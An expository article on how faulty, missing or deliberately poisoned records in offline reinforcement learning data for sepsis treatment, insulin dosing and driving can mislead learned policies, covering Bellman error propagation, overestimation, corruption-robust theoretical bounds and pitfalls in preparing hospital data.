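# Data Quality and Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Training Data for Safety-Critical Settings

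## What is reinforcement learning training data, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action for each situation. Researchers have trained policies to set insulin doses and to steer cars, often from records of what people or controllers did and what happened afterwards. A policy trained this way learns about patients or roads only from those records, so faults in them can lead to harmful treatment or driving decisions.

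### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A state, s, describes the situation at the moment of decision, such as a patient's blood pressure, laboratory results and current drugs. An action, a, is what the decision-maker does, such as raising a dose. A reward, r, is a number that scores the result. These three and the next state, s′, form a transition (s, a, r, s′), which is one unit of training data. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of transitions from one patient stay, drive or machine run.

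A state should contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Hospital data rarely meet that condition. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) distinguishes a patient's true state from observations, such as heart rate, that only partly reflect it. A common remedy is to feed the whole history of observations to a neural network and use the network's summary as the state.

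A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The people or controllers whose decisions produced the data also followed a policy, called the behaviour policy, even if nobody wrote it down. Training aims to find a policy that earns the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

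The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, here as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give it, with slightly simpler notation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

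The left side is the value of taking action a in state s. On the right, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum is the Q-value of the best action a′ in the next state. Suppose a treatment brings no immediate reward and leads with probability 0.8 to a state whose best action is worth 90, and with probability 0.2 to one whose best action is worth 40. The average is 80, so with γ = 0.99 the treatment is worth 79.2.

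A learning program has no access to those probabilities, only to the recorded next state. Q-learning, the classic algorithm built on this equation, therefore learns directly from all four elements of each recorded transition. It computes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) from the reward and next state, then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the result.

### One hour in intensive care, one second on the road

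Neither a hospital nor a car stores transitions. Researchers build them, and the building involves a good many choices.

For the hospital case, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes the full procedure for turning patient records into training data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. In the one-hour version of the procedure, everything recorded between 02:00 and 03:00, for example, becomes one observation of 38 numbers, made up of 33 measurements that change over time and 5 fixed facts about the patient. A neural network combines this observation with those from earlier hours to produce the state.

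The action comes from the following hour, 03:00 to 04:00, so that the treatment follows the observation. Suppose the patient receives 300 millilitres of fluid and vasopressor at a peak rate of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Sun and Tang sort each drug into five levels. Fluid level 3 covers 250 to 500 millilitres and vasopressor level 2 covers 0.08 to 0.20 micrograms, so the action is the pair (3, 2), one of 25 possible pairs. The reward is 0 because this patient is still in the unit. Rewards are always 0 before the last transition of a trajectory, where the reward is 100 if the patient survived and 0 if not. The next state adds the measurements from 03:00 to 04:00, the same hour as the treatment.

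The vehicle log has much shorter time steps. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second driving scenes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Each scene has ten time steps per second, so one second yields ten transitions. Each state contains the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, the positions and velocities of the 15 nearest road users, points along the lanes and crosswalks, the traffic-light state and ten points of the route ahead.

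Guillen-Perez calculates each action from two successive states instead of reading it from the pedals or steering wheel. A simple model of vehicle motion gives the acceleration and steering angle that would have carried the car from one state to the next. If the car slows steadily from 12 to 11 metres per second over one second, each of the ten transitions in that second gets an acceleration of about −1 metre per second squared. Values outside a plausible range (−10 to 8) are set to the nearest limit. The reward is also calculated, by adding credit for progress along the route and subtracting one penalty when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 2.5 seconds and another for harsh manoeuvres. The sum is then mapped into the range from −1 to 1.

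The two recipes discount future rewards over very different time spans. Chi and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Sun and Tang train with γ = 0.99 and one-hour steps, which gives a horizon of 100 hours, longer than any trajectory in their data. Guillen-Perez uses γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a horizon of two seconds.

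Some actions are never recorded. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) is a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive care patients. When a nurse checks a patient's blood glucose and leaves the infusion alone, no "do nothing" action is recorded, so *Insulin4RL* treats every glucose measurement as a decision. It labels the action "maintain" if the infusion rate changes by less than 0.25 units per hour in the window from 5 minutes before to 30 minutes after the measurement. This is sensible, but the label is still an inference about what someone decided.

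### Four ways to collect data

The original form of reinforcement learning is live trial and error, or online learning. The program acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset and collects no new data during training. Live collection suits settings where mistakes have minor consequences. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a robot moves randomly through its real environment, and an offline algorithm then learns to navigate from the recordings.

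In a hospital, the same procedure would mean giving patients partly random treatment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider deploying even a fully trained policy difficult for clinicians, and deploying a partly trained one out of the question. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that unconstrained trial and error is infeasible, costly or dangerous for most real-world problems. Where people can collect live data, the situations missing from the data are mostly those considered too dangerous to enter.

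In simulation, the trial and error happens in software. The UVA/Padova simulator models people with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal studies for testing insulin-control algorithms. Frost and colleagues used 30 of its virtual patients to generate 10 million transitions, with a moderately good policy making the clinician's decisions. Unlike recorded data, a simulator also lets researchers run the finished policy and see what happens. However, a simulator is weak wherever its designers left something out or simplified it. For example, Frost and colleagues drew the gaps between decisions at random, regardless of the patient's condition, and acknowledge that this is not clinically realistic. Real clinicians act within minutes when a patient deteriorates and may wait hours when one is stable.

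Logs of human or controller decisions record real work that was going on anyway, and they are large. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses data from 47,144 intensive care stays, while earlier studies of the same problem used at most 6,843. But a log only shows the outcome of the action taken at each moment, not what would have happened under the alternatives. It often omits the reason for the action too. For example, a doctor may hold back a drug because of how the patient looks, and the database will contain the low dose but not the reason for it.

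Logs contain few emergencies because competent people avoid them. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues that even with a high-quality dataset such as Waymo's, training must sample rare, critical moments more often than they occur in the data.

The fourth source is demonstration, in which an expert performs the task to produce training data, for instance by guiding a robot arm. Demonstrations are usually cleaner than logs but more expensive, and they tend to lack mistakes and the recoveries from them. Levine and colleagues quantify the effect of that gap. If a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the best general guarantee on the number of errors over H steps grows with H²ε, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the expert instead labels the states that the learner itself reaches, the bound grows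 only with Hε. For a run of 100 steps, the difference is a factor of 100. However, this method requires the learner to act, which brings back the original danger.

| Source | Main strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Live trial and error | Shows the results of the policy's own actions | Situations too dangerous to try |
| Simulation | Unlimited trials, and a test bed for the finished policy | Whatever the designers did not model |
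| Logs of past decisions | Large numbers of real cases | Untried alternatives, reasons, rare emergencies |
| Demonstrations | Competent behaviour, recorded for the purpose | Mistakes and recoveries |

Safety-critical fields therefore rely on logs and simulators, and medicine uses logs heavily. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial and two in a simulated environment. The other 45 used only historical data to train and evaluate their policies. This kind of evaluation, called off-policy evaluation, uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform, so faults in the data also affect the estimate.

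### Distribution shift and coverage

A policy that only repeated past decisions would not improve on them. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the doctor or driver had acted differently. A better policy must sometimes act differently from the behaviour policy, which leads to distribution shift, meaning that the states it encounters and the actions it takes will occur in different proportions from those in the data.

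Coverage is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Chi and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of time that the best policy spends on it by the pair's share of the dataset. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy gives a certain drug in a certain condition in 2% of its steps, and that combination makes up 0.1% of the steps in the records, the ratio is 20. The amount of data needed by the algorithm they analyse grows in proportion to C. If a necessary combination never occurs in the records, C is infinite, and more records of the same kind do not help.

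Poor coverage is harmful because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, including those missing from the data. A Q-function trained on recorded actions also assigns values to unrecorded ones, and these may be far too high. The maximum then selects an overvalued action. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an online learner corrects such an error by trying the action and observing its real value, which an offline learner cannot do.

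Three methods come up repeatedly in work on flawed data, and they handle this problem differently.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, ignoring rewards. The learned policy therefore stays close to the data, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it often cannot surpass the behaviour policy. This is a drawback when the recorded decisions were poor.

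While learning Q-values, conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies a penalty that lowers the values of actions unlike those in the data and raises the values of recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of a policy does not exceed its true value on average over the policy's actions. This makes the policy less likely to choose unfamiliar actions.

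*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions that are missing from the dataset. IQL replaces standard Q-learning's maximum over action values with an average over the recorded actions that gives more weight to better outcomes. It then trains a policy to imitate the data, giving more weight to an action the more its value exceeds what is typical for the state.

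The choice of training method can matter a great deal. Guillen-Perez trained a cloned policy and a CQL policy with the same network on the same Waymo data and ran both in a simulator on 1,000 unseen scenes. The cloned policy succeeded in 17.3% of scenes and collided in 31.1%, while the CQL policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. These results come from one simulator, and even the CQL policy failed in almost half the scenes. Cloning is sometimes more competitive. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL was the only offline method to beat it on several realistic datasets from human operators.

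### A classification of defects

Poor coverage limits what a dataset contains, even if every entry is correct. Corruption is a difference between the recorded data and the truth. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) classifies corruption by the element affected. Its basic experiment adds random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states of 30% of the transitions. Corruption can also be classified by cause. Random errors vary in direction, so they partly cancel with enough data. Systematic errors go in the same direction every time, so a larger dataset only repeats them. Deliberate errors come from an attacker, who can place them where they do the most damage. When the attacker aims to change the learned policy, this is called poisoning. The examples in the table are invented.

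| Element | Random | Systematic | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A loose lead gives one false blood pressure | A tilted sensor shifts every obstacle to the left | An attacker adds a faint pattern to chosen camera frames |
| Action | A nurse types 50 units for 5 | The chart holds doses ordered, not doses given | An attacker relabels braking as acceleration |
| Reward | One discharge code is wrong | Deaths after discharge count as survival | An attacker raises the score of a chosen action |
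| Next state | A lost data packet leaves an old position in place | Averaging mixes readings from before and after a dose | An attacker inserts healthy readings after a harmful dose |

Experiments usually corrupt these elements separately, but a real error can affect several at once because the elements often derive from the same measurements. In data of the kind Frost and Harris compiled, one false glucose reading is part of the next state for the decision before it and part of the state for the decision after it. Their reward is a function of the following glucose level, so the earlier decision also receives the wrong reward. Each state includes events from up to seven days back, so the false value can also stay in the patient's later states. In the vehicle log, a single wrong position distorts the speed, which in turn distorts the actions inferred before and after it.

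The errors described so far are present during training, but a trained policy can also receive wrong inputs when it is in use. Yang and colleagues observe that much earlier work on robustness dealt only with this second problem, assuming clean training data and defending the policy against disturbances in use. If a glucose sensor fails while a sound policy is running, the policy may recommend a wrong dose for that patient until somebody replaces the sensor. If false readings enter the training data, the error becomes part of the policy and can affect every patient in a similar state, even when all the sensors work, until somebody retrains the policy on better data.

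## Why can a few bad records mislead a learned policy?

The damage from a bad record depends heavily on where it falls in the data. Q-learning passes errors from later states back to earlier ones. It also takes the maximum over actions, which favours overestimated values, and it estimates the values of rare actions from few records, so one bad record can shift them more. Accidental errors can cause harm in all these ways, and an attacker can cause the same harm deliberately.

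### How one wrong value spreads to earlier states

Suppose a patient's stay has four transitions, starting in states s1, s2, s3 and s4, and ends in death. As in Sun and Tang's sepsis data, the reward is 100 at the end for survival and otherwise 0, so every Q-value along the chain should be 0. If the discharge code wrongly shows survival, the Bellman update with γ = 0.99 sets the value at s4 to 100, the value at s3 to 0.99 × 100 = 99, and so on back to s1.

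A wrong next state has a similar effect. Suppose the final reward is correct, but the transition from s3 has another patient's readings as its next state, and that state has a value of 90. The table shows both cases, assuming the four states have no other records.

| State | Correct Q-value | Wrong final reward | Wrong next state after s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| s3 | 0 | 99 | 89.1 |
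| s2 | 0 | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| s1 | 0 | 97.0 | 87.3 |

Discounting reduces the error by only 1% per step. Averaging over other records reduces it more. If ten patients shared the last state and action, and only one had a wrong code, the error would be 10 at s4 and 9.7 at s1.

The maximum in the Bellman equation passes overestimates back to earlier states more fully than underestimates. If a bad record raises the value of the best action by 20, the value of the state before it rises by nearly 20. If the record instead lowers that value by 20 and another action is worth only 3 less than the best, the maximum switches to the other action, and the earlier state's value falls by only about 3.

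Errors also build up when the data is clean, because a neural network never fits its targets exactly. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this on an artificial chain of up to 4,096 states, where one action moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step updates with updates that add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimated Q-value. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true Q-values. Those errors grew with distance from the end of the chain, and a larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

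The same researchers trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions from simulated robots, and none solved all the tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still treats this build-up of errors as an unsolved problem. Updates that span more steps copy errors fewer times, but Park and colleagues point out that such updates rely on the recorded actions being nearly optimal within each short segment. Corrupted data adds another problem, because each 64-step target contains 64 recorded rewards, any of which may be wrong.

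### Why the maximum favours overestimates

Suppose all 25 dose combinations in the sepsis example are truly worth 50 in some state, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The average of the 25 estimates will be close to 50, but the largest will be close to 52. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected largest of n such errors as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 1.96 for 25.

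Overestimation also occurs when errors are not normally distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a more general result for a state where all m actions have the same true value. If the errors add up to zero and their mean square is C, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For 25 actions and C = 1, this minimum is 0.20. The result holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not independent, so it also covers errors from corrupted records. Random errors partly cancel when estimates are averaged, but taking the maximum selects estimates that are too high.

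Bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to compute another, then compounds the excess. Suppose each of four successive states has 25 equally good actions and fresh errors of the same size. The excess is 1.96 in the last state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.99 × 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.90 in the state before and reaches 7.7 in the first state.

Overestimated values do harm only when the excess is uneven, because an equal excess everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. In practice it is uneven, and *Averaged-DQN* (2016) reports that it is larger where actions have similar values and in states at the start of long trajectories. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a standard deep Q-network on Atari video games, in several games its value estimates ended well above the rewards it earned. In two extreme cases, the scores fell as the overestimation began. The games were deterministic,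 so noise in the environment did not cause the overestimation.

Their remedy, double Q-learning, chooses the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common deep-network version as only a partial fix. The method also depends on the two sets having different errors, but a systematic fault in the data affects both.

### Rare actions rest on few records

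If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 10,000 records has a typical random error of 0.005, and an average over 25 records has a typical random error of 0.1. Bad records also matter more in small samples. Five rewards that are each too high by 1 raise the average over 10,000 records by 0.0005 and the average over 25 records by 0.2.

Q-learning takes the maximum over estimated action values, which can make a few bad records more harmful. Among actions of similar true value, the one tried least has the widest spread of error, so it often has the highest estimate. Conservative Q-learning counters this by penalizing high estimates for actions that are rare in the data, but the penalty does not depend on whether the records are correct. It can also keep the policy from choosing a rare treatment that is better.

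### A limit that no algorithm can beat

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) determines how bad the combined effect can be in the worst case. Its ε-contamination model starts with N correct transitions. An adversary inspects them and replaces any εN with transitions of its choice. The learning algorithm then receives the altered data without being told which transitions changed. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds for accidental errors in the same fraction of records.

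The theorem concerns linear decision processes. Each state-action pair has d known numbers, called features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of them. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case in which every pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs. The performance gap is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy, over H steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order

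d × H × ε

where "order" means up to a constant factor. For any algorithm, some decision process and some attack produce a gap of this size with a fixed probability, however large N is.

The proof starts from the rarest state-action pair. With 100 pairs and 100,000 transitions, at least one pair has 1,000 records or fewer. If ε is 0.5%, the adversary can alter 500 records, enough to change at least half of that pair's records. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, this can move the pair's mean reward by 0.5.

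Now compare two cases. A common treatment succeeds a quarter of the time in both, and the rare pair is another treatment.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward, common treatment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True mean reward, rare treatment | 0 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary does | Nothing | Changes the rare treatment's 500 successes to failures |
| Mean rewards in the data | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
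| Better treatment | Common | Rare |

Because the two datasets look the same, an algorithm must respond to both in the same way. Picking the common treatment loses 0.25 per step in case B, and picking the rare one loses 0.25 per step in case A. Choosing at random with equal odds loses 0.125 per step in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. In the proof, the process stays in the same state until the end, so the loss recurs at every remaining step and grows with H. The adversary can fail, because the rare treatment may by chance have more than 500 successes, so the theorem's result holds with a fixed probability rather than always.

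### Why more data does not close the gap

With 10 million transitions instead of 100,000, the rarest pair may have 100,000 records, but the adversary can now alter 50,000 of them, which is still half. Under full coverage, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm for which the part of the gap due to random sampling shrinks as 1/√N. The part due to corruption is of order (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, where σ measures the noise in the rewards, and does not depend on N.

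The number ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered combination of features. In a table of state-action pairs, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the records. Rebalancing the data can raise ξ only so far, since among 100 pairs at least one must have a share of 1% or less. Larger tables are more fragile. With 400 patient states and 25 actions, there are 10,000 pairs, so an adversary who could alter one record in 10,000 could rewrite every record of some pair.

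Robust supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, is less affected by this problem. For several standard problems, statisticians have found estimators whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. An algorithm that estimates a single mean from 100,000 values between 0 and 1 uses all of them, so altering 0.5% moves the average by at most 0.005. A reinforcement learning dataset combines many small estimation problems, one for each state-action pair, and the adversary can make all its alterations in one of them. In the example, that makes the shift 100 times larger.

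Learning by trial and error also helps here, because the program can collect more records of a rare action. In a companion paper, *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed that an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of episodes can still force a gap of ε/(2(1 − γ)), even with infinite data. That bound does not grow with d, but nobody yet knows whether an online algorithm can match it without additional information.

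### Why partial coverage requires knowing ε

Most real datasets cover some good policy fairly well and much else poorly, so a guarantee should ideally depend only on how well the data cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a guarantee is possible if ε or a close upper bound on it is known, and impossible otherwise.

Their example has two treatments and no later steps. Suppose treatment 1 has 2,000 records with 1,500 successes, a success rate of 0.75, and treatment 2 has 98,000 records with a success rate of 0.50. If the data are clean, treatment 1 is better. But an adversary may have altered 1% of all records, turning 1,000 failures of treatment 1 into successes, in which case its true rate is 0.25. An algorithm that finds the best treatment in every clean dataset must choose treatment 1, so if the data are corrupted, its success rate is 0.25 lower than treatment 2's.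 If treatment 1 has a smaller share of the records, this gap can reach 0.5.

This failure happens even though treatment 2, the better one in the corrupted case, makes up 98% of the data. If the algorithm is given ε = 1%, it can calculate that the true rate of treatment 1 may be as low as 0.25, while that of treatment 2 cannot be much below 0.49, and so choose treatment 2. If the data were clean after all, this choice would lose 0.25. With full coverage, the algorithm does not need to be given ε, but the guarantee weakens as the rarest pair's share of the data falls, so it offers little in a case like this one.

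Hospitals and vehicle operators rarely know what fraction of their records is wrong. To estimate it, they would have to check a sample against a more reliable source, and a random sample may miss errors concentrated in rare situations.

### What the worst case leaves out

The lower bound describes the worst decision process and the worst placement of errors. If the 500 bad records in the example were spread at random, about five would be among the rare pair's 1,000 records, and they would move its mean by at most 0.005 instead of 0.5. Systematic errors can come closer to the worst case, even without an attacker. For example, a faulty monitor that staff use only in emergencies would put all its errors into rare states.

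The adversary in the model is very powerful, but Zhang and colleagues note that the proof still holds if the adversary changes only rewards and knows only how the data were collected, not the individual records. The false rewards in the proof are ordinary zeros and ones, so a check for impossible values would not find them.

The effect of bad records also depends on the decision process. If the rare treatment's true mean is 0.1 and the best alternative's is 0.9, a shift of 0.5 does not change the choice. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for when reward tampering can impose a chosen policy on an online learner in a linear decision process. The test checks whether false rewards for other actions could make the attacker's policy look strictly best in every state it visits, while the rewards for its own actions stay unchanged. This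 is sometimes impossible because actions share features. When it is impossible, an attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to the number of training episodes, even against an algorithm with no special defences. The result does not cover fixed datasets, and resistance to one target policy does not rule out other damage.

### Later bounds for neural networks and sparse problems

Linear features are a strong assumption for camera images or patient histories. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), extends the theory to general classes of functions, which can include neural networks. They measure corruption by ζ, the sum of how far each corrupted reward or transition shifts the Bellman target, so many small errors can count as much as a few large ones.

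Their algorithm gives less weight to a record when few similar records exist, which limits the influence of rare pairs. With n episodes, corruption adds a gap of order ζ/(nC), where C measures how well the data cover the function class. In the linear case the gap is of order dζ/n, which matches the lower bound in its dependence on d and ζ. If ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption adds no more error than ordinary sampling does, but a constant rate of corruption per episode leaves a gap that more episodes do not remove.

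The guarantee has demanding conditions. The function class must contain the true Q-function and every function that a Bellman update can produce from its members, the data must cover the possible states and actions well, and the user must supply ζ. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tuned the corresponding setting instead of using a known ζ.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) considers problems with more features than trajectories, where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. The table gives the corruption part of each bound in the paper's comparison, without logarithmic factors. Here ε is the corrupted fraction, and κ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy, much like Chi and colleagues' coefficient C.

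| What the data must cover | Earlier bounds | Sparse bound |
|---|---|---|
| All features (Zhang and colleagues; Ye and colleagues) | H³√d · ε/ξ | H³s√ε/ξ |
| The best policy only (Zhang and colleagues) | H³√(dκε) | H³√(sκε) |

If 25 of 10,000 features matter, the sparse bound in the second row is 20 times smaller. In the first row, with ε = 0.5%, the sparse bound is about 3.5 times larger, but it needs far less data because the earlier bounds require a sample that grows with d.

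The table also shows that partial coverage weakens the guarantees. In the earlier bounds, the gap grows with ε when the data cover everything, but with √ε when they cover only the best policy. For ε = 0.5%, √ε is 14 times as large as ε. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between full and weaker coverage when several decision-makers learn from preference data. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could remove this difference.

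The sparse bound for partial coverage is also hard to use in practice, because its estimator must search through combinations of features, which takes too long when there are many features. Tran and colleagues offer a faster estimator, but the gap then grows with the fourth root of ε, which is about 0.27 for ε = 0.5%. Another step of the algorithm still has no known efficient solution.

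## What goes wrong when hospital records become training data?

Hospital staff write records to care for patients, not to train policies. Researchers who convert the records into transitions must decide which patients had the disease being studied, which entries count as treatment, how to fill gaps, and what counts as a good result. A wrong decision at any of these steps can introduce systematic errors, which more data does not remove.

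The AI Clinician, which recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis, is a well-documented example. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018) developed it using 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. They extracted 48 variables, grouped them into four-hour windows and assigned each window to one of 750 patient states. The actions were 25 dose combinations, as in Sun and Tang's data, and the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which the medical device company Philips compiled from hospitals across the United States.

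Recent papers still prepare data the way the AI Clinician did, although it is now eight years old and its developers presented it as a proof of concept rather than a tool for clinical use. *ClinSDT* (2026) follows its cohort rules, four-hour windows and 25 actions, and *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds its cohort by the AI Clinician's method.

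### Choosing the patients

Komorowski and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and evidence of organ failure. An infection counts as suspected if the patient had a laboratory culture within 24 hours after starting antibiotics, or started antibiotics within 72 hours after a culture. The earlier of the two events marks the onset of sepsis.

Researchers can apply this definition only in hindsight. If staff take a blood culture at 08:00 on Monday and start antibiotics at 08:00 on Wednesday, the rule places the onset on Monday morning. The AI Clinician's data start up to 24 hours before onset, so this trajectory can begin on Sunday, when nobody could have known that the patient would meet the definition. The early records therefore all come from patients who later turned out to have sepsis, but clinicians using the policy would also see patients who look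 the same and never develop it.

Chart reviewers also disagree about when sepsis begins. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. They were applying a US government quality measure, not Sepsis-3. A computer applies one rule consistently, but the time it picks can still be wrong.

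Sepsis-3 measures organ failure with the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems and runs from 0 to 24. A score at least 2 points above the patient's usual score meets the criterion. Komorowski and colleagues followed earlier research in assuming that every patient's usual score is zero. A patient with long-standing kidney failure may have a usual score of 2, so any suspected infection would put that patient in the cohort.

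Exclusions can also distort the data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for steroid doses on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They left out patients who never received steroids and patients with fewer than three daily observations. The cohort therefore contains no one who died before a first dose. A patient first treated on day 4, for example, must have survived to day 4, which can make waiting look safer than it is. The learned policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them, and in a second database it tended to start them later. Excluding untreated patients may explain part of this pattern. *medR* (2026) removes patients with more than 60% of their data missing and stays shorter than 24 hours, which excludes the patients who died fastest.

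*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, 2025) criticizes sepsis research for relying on old datasets and on preparation steps that others cannot reproduce. Huang's public alternative contains 35,239 patients from MIMIC-IV and adds mechanical ventilation and antibiotics to the treatment data. The AI Clinician's actions covered only fluids and vasopressors, because more treatments would have required a much larger dataset. If antibiotics cure a patient but are missing from the treatment data, training credits the recovery to the fluids and vasopressors given at the same time.

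### Turning chart entries into doses

The action in a transition should be the dose that reached the patient. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply to critics, reports more than 10,000 different free-text labels in eRI for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a standard vasopressor. A search for the drug's name will miss some abbreviations and misspellings, and each missed label can make a treated patient appear untreated. If the drug then raises the patient's blood pressure, the data show a recovery without treatment.

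Unit errors also change the action. A patient weighing 80 kilograms who receives 8 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute gets 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is in the second-lowest of the AI Clinician's four non-zero dose ranges. If a program treats the 8 as already divided by body weight, the action moves to the highest range, which starts at 0.45. Komorowski and colleagues searched for outliers, converted temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius where necessary and capped values at plausible limits. A cap would not correct this error, because any cap above 0.45 leaves the dose in the highest range.

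Converting doses of different drugs to a common equivalent can also introduce errors. Zhang, Liang and colleagues express all steroids as hydrocortisone, multiplying prednisone doses by 4 and methylprednisolone doses by 5. A 40-milligram dose of methylprednisolone becomes 200 milligrams, but if it were mislabeled as hydrocortisone, it would stay at 40.

Some hospitals never recorded the dose that patients received. Many in eRI stored vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions but not the running rates of infusion pumps. A prescription shows what a doctor ordered, but a nurse may adjust the pump several times afterwards. Komorowski and colleagues expected at least six records per patient per day for fluids and for vasopressors, and excluded hospitals for years when the average was lower. This removed 331 of the 459 intensive care units. MIMIC-III averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1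 vasopressor records a day.

Entries can also have the wrong time. A nurse who starts an infusion in an emergency may chart it an hour later, which can move the dose into the next window. Laboratory results can appear too early because the databases store them under the time of sampling, so the AI Clinician had some results before the treating doctors did. When the developers moved the slower tests in eRI four hours later, the policy's estimated value changed from 84.5 to 85.1, which was not a significant difference. That check covered only the evaluation of a finished policy, not the effect of training on results that appear too early.

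A more careful design separates the state from the treatment by taking the state from the window before the decision. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), like Sun and Tang, used this design in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of daily decisions about diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in 36,570 hospital stays.

### Missing values carry information

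Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a missing result is itself evidence about the patient. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan et al., 2019) cites a study of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86% of them, the presence of the test in a patient's record was significantly associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result.

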